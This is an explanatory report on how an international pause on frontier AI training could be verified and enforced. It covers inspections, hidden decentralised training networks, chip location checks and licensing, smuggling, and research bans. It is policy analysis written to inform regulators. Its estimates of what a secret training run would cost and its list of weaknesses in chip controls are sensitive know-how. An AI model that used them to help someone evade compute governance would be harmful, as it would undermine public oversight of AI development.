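Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were doing, because the treaty allows running existing models but bans training large new ones. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Built-in monitoring on the chips might eventually replace some inspectors.

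*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware in every data centre and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to check the results. But no such scheme can check a data centre inspectors do not know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for a verification system, does not cover undeclared sites, which it treats as more a political problem than a technical one.

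### Why the United States and China would have to lead

Neither the United States nor China could stop AI progress alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a US pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

The two governments would make up the initial Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Together they could put strong pressure on other countries to join. Members would keep their access to chips and could share the coalition's computing clusters. MIRI suggests that members also ban imports of AI services developed in countries that refuse to join. It argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so they would find it hard to stay out.

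Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is a special case because of its disputed status. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

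The plan would require the United States to give up its lead in AI and let Chinese officials veto training runs in American data centres. China would have to admit American inspectors on the same terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to this, and they propose reaching it in stages. They argue that leaders who believed in even a 10% chance of human extinction would accept such terms. That may be true, but the treaty cannot convince leaders that the risk is that high.

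### Could a network of small sites beat the limit?

Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, examined the treaty's weakest point in 2026. The original draft already banned people from training a model across many small sites without declaring them. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". If inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

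The draft's limit of 25 gigabits a second was meant to help. Almost no home or office has a connection that fast, and developers have usually considered slower ones impractical for training. But Covenant-72B's participants uploaded at 110 megabits a second, less than a two-hundredth of the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a warning that the usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable".

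Rahman built a simulator that uses results from published experiments to predict how well larger networks would perform. It suggests that a network of unregistered sites could still pass 10²⁴ FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which models face extra rules, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶.

Hardware costs rise much faster than the size of the training run, increasing more than 120-fold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip limit would therefore be a serious obstacle to anyone trying to match the frontier in secret, but a weak one to anyone going slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP.

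These estimates are rough because the experiments behind them used at most 16 copies training in parallel, of models with at most 16 billion parameters. Rahman extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B supports the method, since it did better than the simulator's cautious assumptions implied, but it used only a twentieth of the computing in a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Some other assumptions favour the evader, such as unlimited good training data and sites that all finish their work on time. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain.

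The simulator also lets a secret run last about two years, far longer than developers take today. The reason is a side effect of the treaty. A very long run normally makes no sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting, in years:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which gives:

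T = 1 ÷ (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2 years

This weakens one of the treaty's safeguards. MIRI chose 16 chips partly because they would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which it considered impractically long. On Rahman's assumptions, a run of that length would barely be worth attempting. But longer runs give investigators more time to find them, and Rahman expects this to push some evaders towards shorter ones.

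### Six ways to catch a hidden network

Rahman rated six countermeasures on how well they would work against states and against non-state groups, such as companies, and on how much they would burden people who have nothing to do with secret training. The ratings are one researcher's judgement and assume that governments have put each measure in place.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
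|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Surprise inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and require owners to report every sale, transfer or disposal. It works well against decentralised networks because they are inefficient. At ordinary broadband speeds, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much across many sites as in one place, so the operator has to obtain more chips and is more likely to leave gaps in the records. The registry would be most useful if chips could prove their location, which current chips are not built to do. Chips sold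 without that ability would remain a weakness for as long as they worked.

Such a registry would go further than the treaty. Scher and colleagues ask governments only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips, because they expect few chips to be unaccounted for once all the larger clusters are on record. Rahman's findings suggest they should have been stricter. The low burden depends on which chips the registry covers. Registering data centre chips would affect mostly businesses. But Pluralis trained its models largely on consumer GPUs, and a registry that included those would affect millions of households.

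Whistleblowers threaten a hidden network of hundreds or thousands of sites because it needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one, and any of them might report it. A single secret data centre can run with a small, trusted team. Rahman proposes a programme modelled on one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty. The US Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would offer similar rewards for reporting smuggled AI chips. Such a programme could start at once because it requires no new technology.

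The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, but it does not promise them money. Scher and colleagues worry that governments might see rewards as paying people to betray their own countries.

Rewards would do less against a small operation. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs $1.6 million of hardware, only about three times the value of the chips that anyone may keep unregistered, so few people would need to know about the run. Rewards would also add little against an open network of volunteers, because its existence is already public.

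Under the treaty's rules for surprise inspections, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search anyone leaving. Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 nuclear inspections a year that the United States and Russia allowed each other. Evidence found at one site could lead to the rest of the network. However, with the newest methods, training can continue when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

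The memory limit is the only measure that MIRI added to the treaty because of this study. The original definition of a cluster counted only computing speed. But memory determines how large a model a site can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster could therefore stay below 16 H100-equivalents and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could. The amended definition also requires registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

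An evader would then have to train a smaller model for longer or split a large model between sites. The first option wastes computing, because a small model gains less and less from extra training. The second requires sending far more data over the internet. Rahman calculates that the amendment would force an evader to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

MIRI's published figures for the added cost differ. Its blog post says the amendment "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while Rahman's full paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would raise the hardware bill from $31 million to about $46 million. A rich company could afford either increase. Computing power per dollar has been improving by about 37% a year, which would cancel out a 50% increase in around 16 months. At the 6% a year that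 Rahman expects under the treaty, this would take seven years. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, because each one needs equipment and staff and is another place for investigators to find.

Rahman says that the memory limit would hardly affect anyone else, since research workstations and standard servers with eight H100s fall well below it. This is less true of newer machines. A server with eight B200s, at about 190 gigabytes per chip, holds roughly 1,500 gigabytes. But such a server also exceeds the original limit on computing power, so the amendment adds nothing to its owner's obligations.

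Asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic scores poorly on every criterion. Almost all traffic is encrypted, so providers can see only how much data moves and where it goes. Each site in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would send and receive less data than an average American home connection can carry. Providers would have to monitor everybody's traffic for a pattern that might not stand out. Rahman says more research might still lead to a reliable method, but expects evaders to keep the advantage.

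### Slowing down everyone's internet

Capping internet speeds is the only measure that Rahman rates high against non-state groups and still rejects. It attacks something that a network cannot do without, since the sites have to exchange their updates. In the simulator, the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP depends heavily on the speed of the connection:

| Connection speed at each site | Estimated cost of hardware |
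|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | $31 million |
| 30 megabits a second | $119 million |
| 10 megabits a second | $2.8 billion |

At 10 megabits a second, the run costs about 90 times as much as at 100. Very few private groups could pay that.

But a cap would have to apply to nearly everyone. A site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford a better connection, and there are too many broadband customers to check who has a good reason for one. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits a second and uploads at 57. A cap of 10 would make downloads about 30 times slower for the whole country to stop a few secret projects. Rahman calls this "extreme" and "politically unpalatable".

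A milder cap of 30 megabits a second would be a poor compromise. Ordinary users would lose about nine-tenths of their download speed, while an evader's costs would rise only fourfold, which a well-funded company might still pay. The cap would also do little to stop a government, which could exempt its own sites or connect them by private cable.

This proposal shows the conflict between effectiveness and political acceptability more clearly than most, because a government would have to explain to voters why it had made their internet extremely slow to guard against a danger most of them had never seen. Registries and whistleblower rewards are rated just as effective against private groups, and most people would never notice them.

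### What a state could still do

None of the six measures is rated high against a state. Most depend on the government to enforce them, and here the government would be the one cheating. It could falsify its registry. Its employees might fear prison or worse if they talked, and another country's whistleblower programme would struggle to reach them.

A state might not bother with small sites at all. Suppose that it hid 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of MIRI's guess for the whole world, in a single building. In a year they could do:

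10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 300 times the treaty's limit and more than half the size of Grok 4's run. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of about this size from its buildings, heat and power supply. Spreading the chips out would make them harder to see from above, but the state would need more chips and many more people to get the same result. Either way, the treaty makes cheating slower and riskier but doesn't rule it out.

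The inspection rules are weaker than they need to be. As drafted, an inspection requires the agreement of the whole Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a project. Negotiators could remove the veto by denying a country a vote on its own inspection, though both powers might then refuse to sign.

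A veto would look very much like an admission of guilt, so it would not end the matter. Under the treaty, both powers are expected to keep spying on each other, and their agencies receive everything the inspectors learn. MIRI hopes that a government which takes the danger seriously will be afraid to cheat, and that any violations that go undetected will be too small to produce a superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that the second hope is a gamble, since nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take.

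## Chips that report their location or run only licensed work

Building some enforcement into AI chips would make inspectors' work easier. Researchers have proposed chips that verify their location, stop working without a current licence, block fast connections to unapproved chips, or run only approved programs. Location checks would only give a regulator information, whereas the other designs could stop a training run that nobody had found. This makes the other designs more useful against a decentralised network, but much harder for chipmakers, foreign buyers and the public to accept.

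### Measuring distance by signal delay

Export officials have no reliable way to learn where a chip ends up after it is sold. In 2024, Brass and Aarne proposed a technical way to check a chip's location in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

1. A regulator or chipmaker sets up "landmark" servers at known places around the world.
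2. A landmark sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that the right chip answered.
3. The landmark measures how long the exchange took and works out the one-way time, T, in milliseconds.
4. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most D = 200 × T kilometres away.
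5. Several landmarks repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where their circles overlap.

Suppose that a Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and that the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Real measurements between data centres in the two cities give a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds:

D = 200 × 4.665 = 933 km

That circle does not reach China. If the company secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the circle's radius would be 4,848 kilometres. The regulator could no longer rule out that the chip was in China and would have a reason to investigate.

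An owner can easily delay the replies, but this only widens the circle of possible locations and looks suspicious. Speeding them up is harder. A private fibre line avoids the detours of ordinary internet traffic, so it could defeat a system calibrated to typical delays, but it cannot beat the limit of 200 kilometres per millisecond. A radio or laser link could beat it, since light travels through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the regulator allowed for that, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, a range that includes part of China, so the regulator would need a closer landmark. IAPS found that this stricter test might wrongly fail more than half of the chips whose owners report their location truthfully.

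IAPS estimates that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to catch smuggling and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

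The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could load it onto a second device in Tokyo, which would answer on behalf of the chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by small physical peculiarities that an owner cannot copy. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. If a chip checks its own location, the data centre's owner can run fake servers that pose as nearby landmarks, unless the chip also authenticates the servers, according to an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

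Location checks alone would do little against a decentralised run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that the cheapest hidden network for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have 544 chips, 16 at each of 34 sites. If every site were in the country where the company bought the chips, all the chips would pass. The regulator also could not easily tell whether a building held 16 chips or 32, because the method is accurate to about 10 kilometres at best. With a registry, investigators could follow up chips that had stopped reporting or had moved. Even that would not threaten an open network of volunteers, because its members are not hiding where they live.

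### Licences that run out

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger control called offline licensing, in which each licence is a digital key that unlocks a fixed amount of computing. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had proposed it in 2024.

1. The regulator writes a licence for one particular chip, numbers it and signs it with a private key.
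2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its tamper-resistant memory. It rejects forgeries, licences for other chips and licences that it has already used.
3. A meter inside the chip counts the work done. Clock cycles are a good measure, because they are easy to count and roughly track the number of operations.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner enters a new licence.

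As an illustration, take a licence for 10²¹ FLOP on an H100 working at full speed:

10²¹ ÷ (990 × 10¹² FLOP per second) ≈ 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use up 10,000 such licences. If the regulator stopped issuing them, every controlled chip in the network would stop within 12 days of full-time work, including chips that inspectors had not located. Regulators would then have a way to shut down a leaderless network, which they otherwise lack. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken licensing less than it weakens limits on clusters, since a chip needs its licence wherever it is.

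The regulator would still have to know whose licences to refuse. Thirty-four shell companies, each requesting licences for 16 chips, would look like 34 small businesses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests approving renewals automatically in normal times and refusing them when the risk is high, and calls the result a "controllable pause button". But if the regulator could not tell which chips belonged to the network, it would have to pause everyone's chips, shutting down ordinary AI services along with the hidden run.

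Companies already sell hardware with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence, as Intel does with Intel On Demand. AI chips do not yet work this way, and it is unclear how soon they could. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects licensing to need a new generation of chips and probably a legal mandate. A basic version might arrive sooner, because public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the necessary security features. If so, Nvidia could add licensing within about a year by updating the firmware, the chip's built-in software. However, without extra hardware protection, an owner could defeat this version by physically tampering with the chip.

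Tampering matters more here than in most computer security, because the attacker owns the chip and can take it apart in private. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) compares such controls to the copy protection on films and games. Rohlf points out that a single software flaw might unlock every chip of the same design, and argues that a good system would force attackers to break each chip separately. A state could probably afford to break a few thousand chips one by one, while a volunteer could not break any that way but could download someone else's software exploit.

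### Fast links only within a fixed set

Kulp and colleagues also proposed selling chips in a "fixed set", or pod. Chips in a pod could exchange data with each other at full speed, but only very slowly with anything outside. Each chip would check at start-up that the other chips in the pod were the approved ones, and would disable itself if someone had changed the firmware or added a chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version that gives each chip a cryptographic identity and limits how many other chips it can exchange data with. A regulator could raise or lower the limit later.

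The aim is to let people use AI models but not train large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a model can run on just enough chips to hold it in memory, which was about ten for some of the best models in 2024. The questions and answers passing in and out are small. Training across pods (groups of chips) requires far more traffic, and the designers hope to make such training about 100 times slower.

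Low-communication training undermines the fixed-set idea because it works over slow links. A pod big enough to run a good model is also big enough to serve as a node in a decentralised training run. Limiting chips to fixed sets of eight B200s would hardly have hindered Covenant-72B's participants, as long as the sets could still connect to each other at ordinary internet speeds.

A much lower limit would seriously slow decentralised training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 1 megabit a second as an example, less than a hundredth of the speed at which Covenant-72B's participants uploaded. At that speed, each of their 70-second exchanges, which followed only 20 minutes of training, would have taken more than two hours. But honest customers would also need nearly six days to load the 62-gigabyte model from INTELLECT-2 onto a pod.

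The fixed set is also unusually sensitive to tampering. An evader has to break every chip to cheat on licences, but with a fixed set, according to O'Gara and colleagues, a few compromised devices could carry the averaged updates between pods of untouched chips. The fixed set would also cause problems for honest owners, since chips in large clusters often fail and a pod that rejects unfamiliar chips may also reject a replacement.

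No AI chip on sale has such a restriction. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the rest of the computer, but its fast links to other chips would probably need additional encryption hardware. Older chips could still join any cluster.

### The chips already sold

All these controls would apply mainly to future chips, while millions of existing ones would keep working without them. Redesigning a chip can take several years, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of uncontrolled chips grows with every month of delay. They therefore favour measures that could also work on existing hardware.

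Firmware updates only partly solve this. A cloud company would install one if the law required it. Location checks may need only such an update, since IAPS thinks the security modules in current Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support them. But someone planning a secret run, the kind of owner it matters most to reach, would leave the old firmware in place and keep the chips away from the manufacturer.

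Old chips also stay useful for longer in decentralised training than in a modern data centre. Rahman found that the best choice for an evader is often the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. Rahman estimates that 625 sites with 50 A100s each could match the computing used to train Meta's large 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B, for about $440 million. That is 31,250 chips, or 0.15% of the 20.2 million that *How to Catch a GPU* counted worldwide. MIRI's new memory limit would require sites of that size to register, but the evader could use a larger number of smaller sites.

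An evader could use a mix of chips, since the newest version of DiLoCo can combine faster and slower ones. In Rahman's scenarios a mixture did no better than identical chips, but it would let a network use whatever chips it could buy.

Rohlf concludes that the controls offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has them, because an adversary will use the ones without. This is true for the first several years, when a network could meet its needs from a tiny fraction of the existing stock. But if all new chips had working controls, the unrestricted ones would become scarcer as they wore out, and an evader would have to pay more for them and buy from more people. The controls would therefore eventually give some protection, but they would have to be in place long before a government needed them.

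### Smuggled chips

Smuggling into China gives some idea of how well governments can track AI chips today. The United States has restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but MIRI's low estimate is that 100,000 H100s have been smuggled in. That is more than 180 times the 544 chips in Rahman's network.

The high end is ten times larger because so little is known about the trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that large numbers of chips are probably reaching China and that existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data on the trade.

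In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and the newer H200s. At about $31,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough for nine of Rahman's networks but only a twentieth of the lowest estimate of how many have reached China.

Chips sold legally are also hard to track. The US government has since allowed sales of H200s to China under licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the conditions on these sales as difficult to audit or enforce once the chips have arrived. These export licences are legal permissions and don't affect whether a chip works.

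Smuggling does not prove that a domestic registry would fail, because smugglers move chips to a country whose government will not help American investigators, whereas a registry could rely on inspections and local courts. It does suggest that sales records alone are unlikely to account for every batch of a few hundred chips. Location checks would help most with smuggling, since they can detect a chip that should be in Malaysia but responds too slowly to be there.

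### The Chip Security Act and the fear of kill switches

The Chip Security Act is one of the mildest proposals and the one that has come closest to becoming law in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to require location verification for advanced AI chips sold abroad, leaving the choice of method open. A year later supporters were still making their case, and CNAS (2026) recommended location checks to stop scarce chips from going to smugglers.

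Nvidia campaigned against building controls into chips under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that the bill required none of these. The bill states that it may not be read as requiring anything that would impair a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", the latter of which would disable a chip outside a permitted area.

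That clause makes the bill easier to support but much less useful against decentralised training. It rules out mechanisms such as licences and fixed sets. A regulator could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but could not turn it off. The bill also covers only exports, so it would not apply to a network of chips bought and used inside the United States. It would not be draconian, since most of the burden would fall on chipmakers and exporters.

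China's reaction shows why Nvidia was worried. Even the prospect of an American law gave Beijing a reason to distrust American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

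A real kill switch would give Beijing a much better reason to distrust American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Beijing can already approve imports selectively or require buyers to purchase Chinese alternatives as well. Chinese manufacturers would then gain customers, and American regulators would have no control over their chips. Only an agreement that included China could prevent this, and each side would have to be sure that the other could not switch off its rival's chips at will.

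O'Gara and colleagues make the opposite commercial argument. If regulators could trust a chip to report its location or restrict its own use, they might allow sales to countries they would otherwise cut off. Chipmakers would gain buyers in return for accepting the controls. This seems plausible for countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which want American chips and have no comparable industry of their own, but less so for China.

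Licensing also raises a domestic objection, because whoever issued the licences could shut down a company or a university laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that so much central control could lead to surveillance or stifle legitimate work. CNAS (2024) would limit the danger by applying such mechanisms mainly to the specialised data centre chips that export controls already cover. That would spare households but leave out the consumer GPUs that Pluralis used.

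### Should powerful chips run only approved programs?

A proposal on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, would reach further into private life by requiring that "AI chips that cost $1k+ can only run signed code". An authority would examine a program and attach a digital signature. The chip would check the signature against a key in its memory and would not run the program if the signature was missing or the code had changed.

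Chips that run only licensed software could stop a decentralised run directly, because they would not run its training program. But the licensing authority would struggle to decide what to sign, since a general-purpose program for training neural networks works equally well for a student's small model and one node's share of a frontier model. The authority would have to approve only software with built-in limits, such as a cap on model size or a ban on exchanging updates with other sites. Researchers who write their own GPU programs would need a special exemption or approval for every change. AI chips already check the signature on their own firmware, but they run whatever programs their owners choose. A leaked signing key or a flaw in the check would let unapproved software through, and older chips would lack the check altogether.

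The idea's defender appears to be Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and whom the critic, Nick Tarleton, names as a participant in the exchange. The defender argued that the rule would hardly change anyone's life, since iPhones and Android phones run only signed code and most people play video games on consoles that do the same.

Tarleton answered that no law imposes those restrictions, and that people who dislike them can easily buy an unrestricted machine. This is a strong reply, because someone who wants to write games can buy a PC instead of a console, whereas under the proposed rule nobody could legally buy a new high-end GPU that ran their own unapproved code. The price limit matters too, because the best gaming cards cost well over $1,000.

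But Tarleton also conceded that if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply, most people would keep the freedoms that matter, and it might be fair to call the rule no more invasive than nuclear inspections. On that reading, whether the measure is draconian depends largely on which chips count as AI chips.

Supporters of chip regulation disagree about how long that line could last. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal under which nobody would lose an existing laptop or phone. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, which the essay predicts for the mid-2030s, governments might cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not be used to train AI. The rules might affect people who run old servers at home sooner, because data centre chips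 become affordable as they age.

All these dates assume that training does not become much more efficient. The defender of signed code accepted that a rule for expensive chips would fail once ordinary PCs were enough for training, and proposed stopping research into more efficient training before then.

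## A ban on research that makes training cheaper

Any limit on chips weakens as researchers learn to train AI with less computing power. MIRI's treaty would therefore ban much of that research, including work on decentralised training. The ban would probably slow progress, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it against small groups, and American courts might not allow it.

### How fast a chip limit decays

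Scher and colleagues take their figure of a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given ability from Ho and colleagues (2024). An ability that takes C₀ FLOP today would then take C₀ ÷ 3ᵗ after t years. The treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but in five years a developer could get the same result with:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than half of the 10²² FLOP at which the treaty starts to require permission. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unregistered, would finish the run in about three days, and a single H100 would take seven weeks. By MIRI's comparison of H100s with PCs, a typical home computer would take between five and sixteen months, if its memory could hold the model. Ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor them.

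Some newer estimates are close to threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, and found that it falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware, and without them, better algorithms account for about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites this alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

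Other estimates are much higher. Developers also improve models after the main training, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that this adds a further threefold gain each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least computing, and finds that the amount required halves every two months.

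| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| Threefold from training, threefold from later improvements | 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| MIRI, for catching up with earlier models | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The 60-fold figure cannot describe a lasting trend. If that rate held for five years, one H100 could do the work of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a second. The figure also measures how fast developers match a score that somebody else has already reached. This is easier than reaching it first, because they can copy known methods or train on a stronger model's answers. The treaty would leave existing models in use and aims to stop people from building more capable ones, so the slower rates seem more relevant.

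Even those estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects many estimates, most of them several-fold a year, and warns against trusting the specific numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much models improve each year on a fixed training budget, and its results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the same scale of ability.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured algorithmic progress may come from training runs growing about fourfold a year, and less from a steady flow of new ideas. This is because some methods save far more computing in large runs than in small ones. If that is right, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the decay of its own limits, perhaps a great deal.

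Scher and colleagues do not want to depend on that, because they worry about sudden jumps as well as the average rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A steady threefold decline each year would give governments ample warning that the limits were failing, but another invention of that size might give them none. Some researchers also work on kinds of AI that may need far less computing than today's. People learn from much less data than language models do, which means that much more efficient methods must be possible.

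### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty restricts only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty hard to verify. It lists four kinds:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- distributed or decentralised training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that help them evade the compute thresholds
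- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A new international office, the Research Controls division, would class each activity as either banned or controlled, and governments would monitor the controlled ones. Member countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The treaty allows and encourages them to continue with AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or self-driving cars.

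Officials would find it hard to tell in advance which research will make training cheaper and which only serves a particular use. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. An official reading it at the time might well have classed it as research on translation.

The ban on decentralised methods would cover research that companies now publish openly, probably including much of the work on DiLoCo and the methods that Prime Intellect and Pluralis are developing. But people could still use methods that have already been published. Rahman's estimate that a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs $31 million of hardware is already based on published methods, so the ban would only stop the price from falling further.

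The limits on training would not stop this kind of research by themselves, because the experiments are so small. Training a model with 400 million parameters, the largest size in the original DiLoCo paper, on 20 billion tokens takes:

6 × 400 million × 20 billion ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is one two-hundredth of the amount that requires permission, and 16 H100s could run such an experiment in under an hour. A team could therefore run hundreds of them on chips it did not have to register.

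For larger runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. The check is clever because research is of little use until someone trains a model with it. But it would work only on declared runs, and the operators of a hidden network would not declare theirs.

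### Watching a few thousand specialists

Inspectors cannot observe ideas directly, so the treaty would have them monitor the researchers most likely to make banned discoveries. Officials from the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics or now worked on closely related ones, and the researcher's own government could observe. The officials would keep track of where these researchers worked and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. Each country would set penalties and give researchers a secure way to report banned discoveries they made by accident.

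Whether this is practical depends on how many people inspectors have to watch. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the reports on six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model.

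The groups outside that circle are much larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A medium-sized agency could interview 5,000 people, but interviewing 70,000, many of them students, would be draconian by the definition used here, since few of them have ever trained a frontier model.

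Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills abroad. AI researchers would cost more because companies pay them so much, but a few thousand generous salaries would still cost little compared with an arms treaty.

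*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later MIRI paper, examines in more detail how countries that distrust each other could verify compliance with a research ban. It leaves open which research to ban. According to MIRI, it covers more than 20 options, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. Software could do most of the reviewing and pass only suspicious cases to a person, which would protect trade secrets. The easiest step is to protect whistleblowers.

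These methods work best for detecting large projects. A hundred researchers cannot easily disappear from conferences and job records, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Interviews would be unlikely to uncover such a project unless one of those researchers was already on the list.

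### When AI systems do the research

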